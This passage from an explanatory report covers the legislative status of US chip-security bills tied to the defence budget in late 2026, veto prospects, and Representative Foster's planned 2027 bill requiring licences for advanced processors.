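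The three bills had therefore got past the stage at which GAIN AI failed. Eastland's sources expected leaders to release the full defence bill within days. The defence bill was still pending as of 6 December, so the Chip Security Act's final text had not been made public, neither chamber had held a final vote on it, and the president had not signed it.

The remaining risks had little to do with chips. Twelve senators, including Warren, wanted leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The House had passed its own version by only four votes. If Congress failed to finish before 3 January, the chip bills would lapse with all other pending legislation, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

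A veto looked unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wanted the military spending and the money for the Iran war, so he would have to sign almost anything that came with them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, guessed there was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His guess was published on the day Scott gave his approval, which should have raised the odds.

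### Foster's plan for a licensing bill

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the scandal had increased support among his colleagues and that he would propose a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The new bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

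This would bring back the operating licence that researchers at CNAS and RAND studied in 2024 and that the sponsors left out of the 2025 bill. It would also revive the industry's best objection, that an attacker could shut down honest owners' chips. The seriousness of that risk would depend on who issued the licences, how long each one lasted and whether the rule covered chips already in use. Infobae's account of the plan leaves all three unclear.

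Foster's party will control both chambers in 2027, but its 56 senators fall short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a separate bill far more easily than a defence budget. Foster would probably need to win Republican votes or attach his proposal to the next NDAA. He would also be asking for a power to disable chips, which the current bill's sponsors have spent more than a year assuring people their bill does not require.
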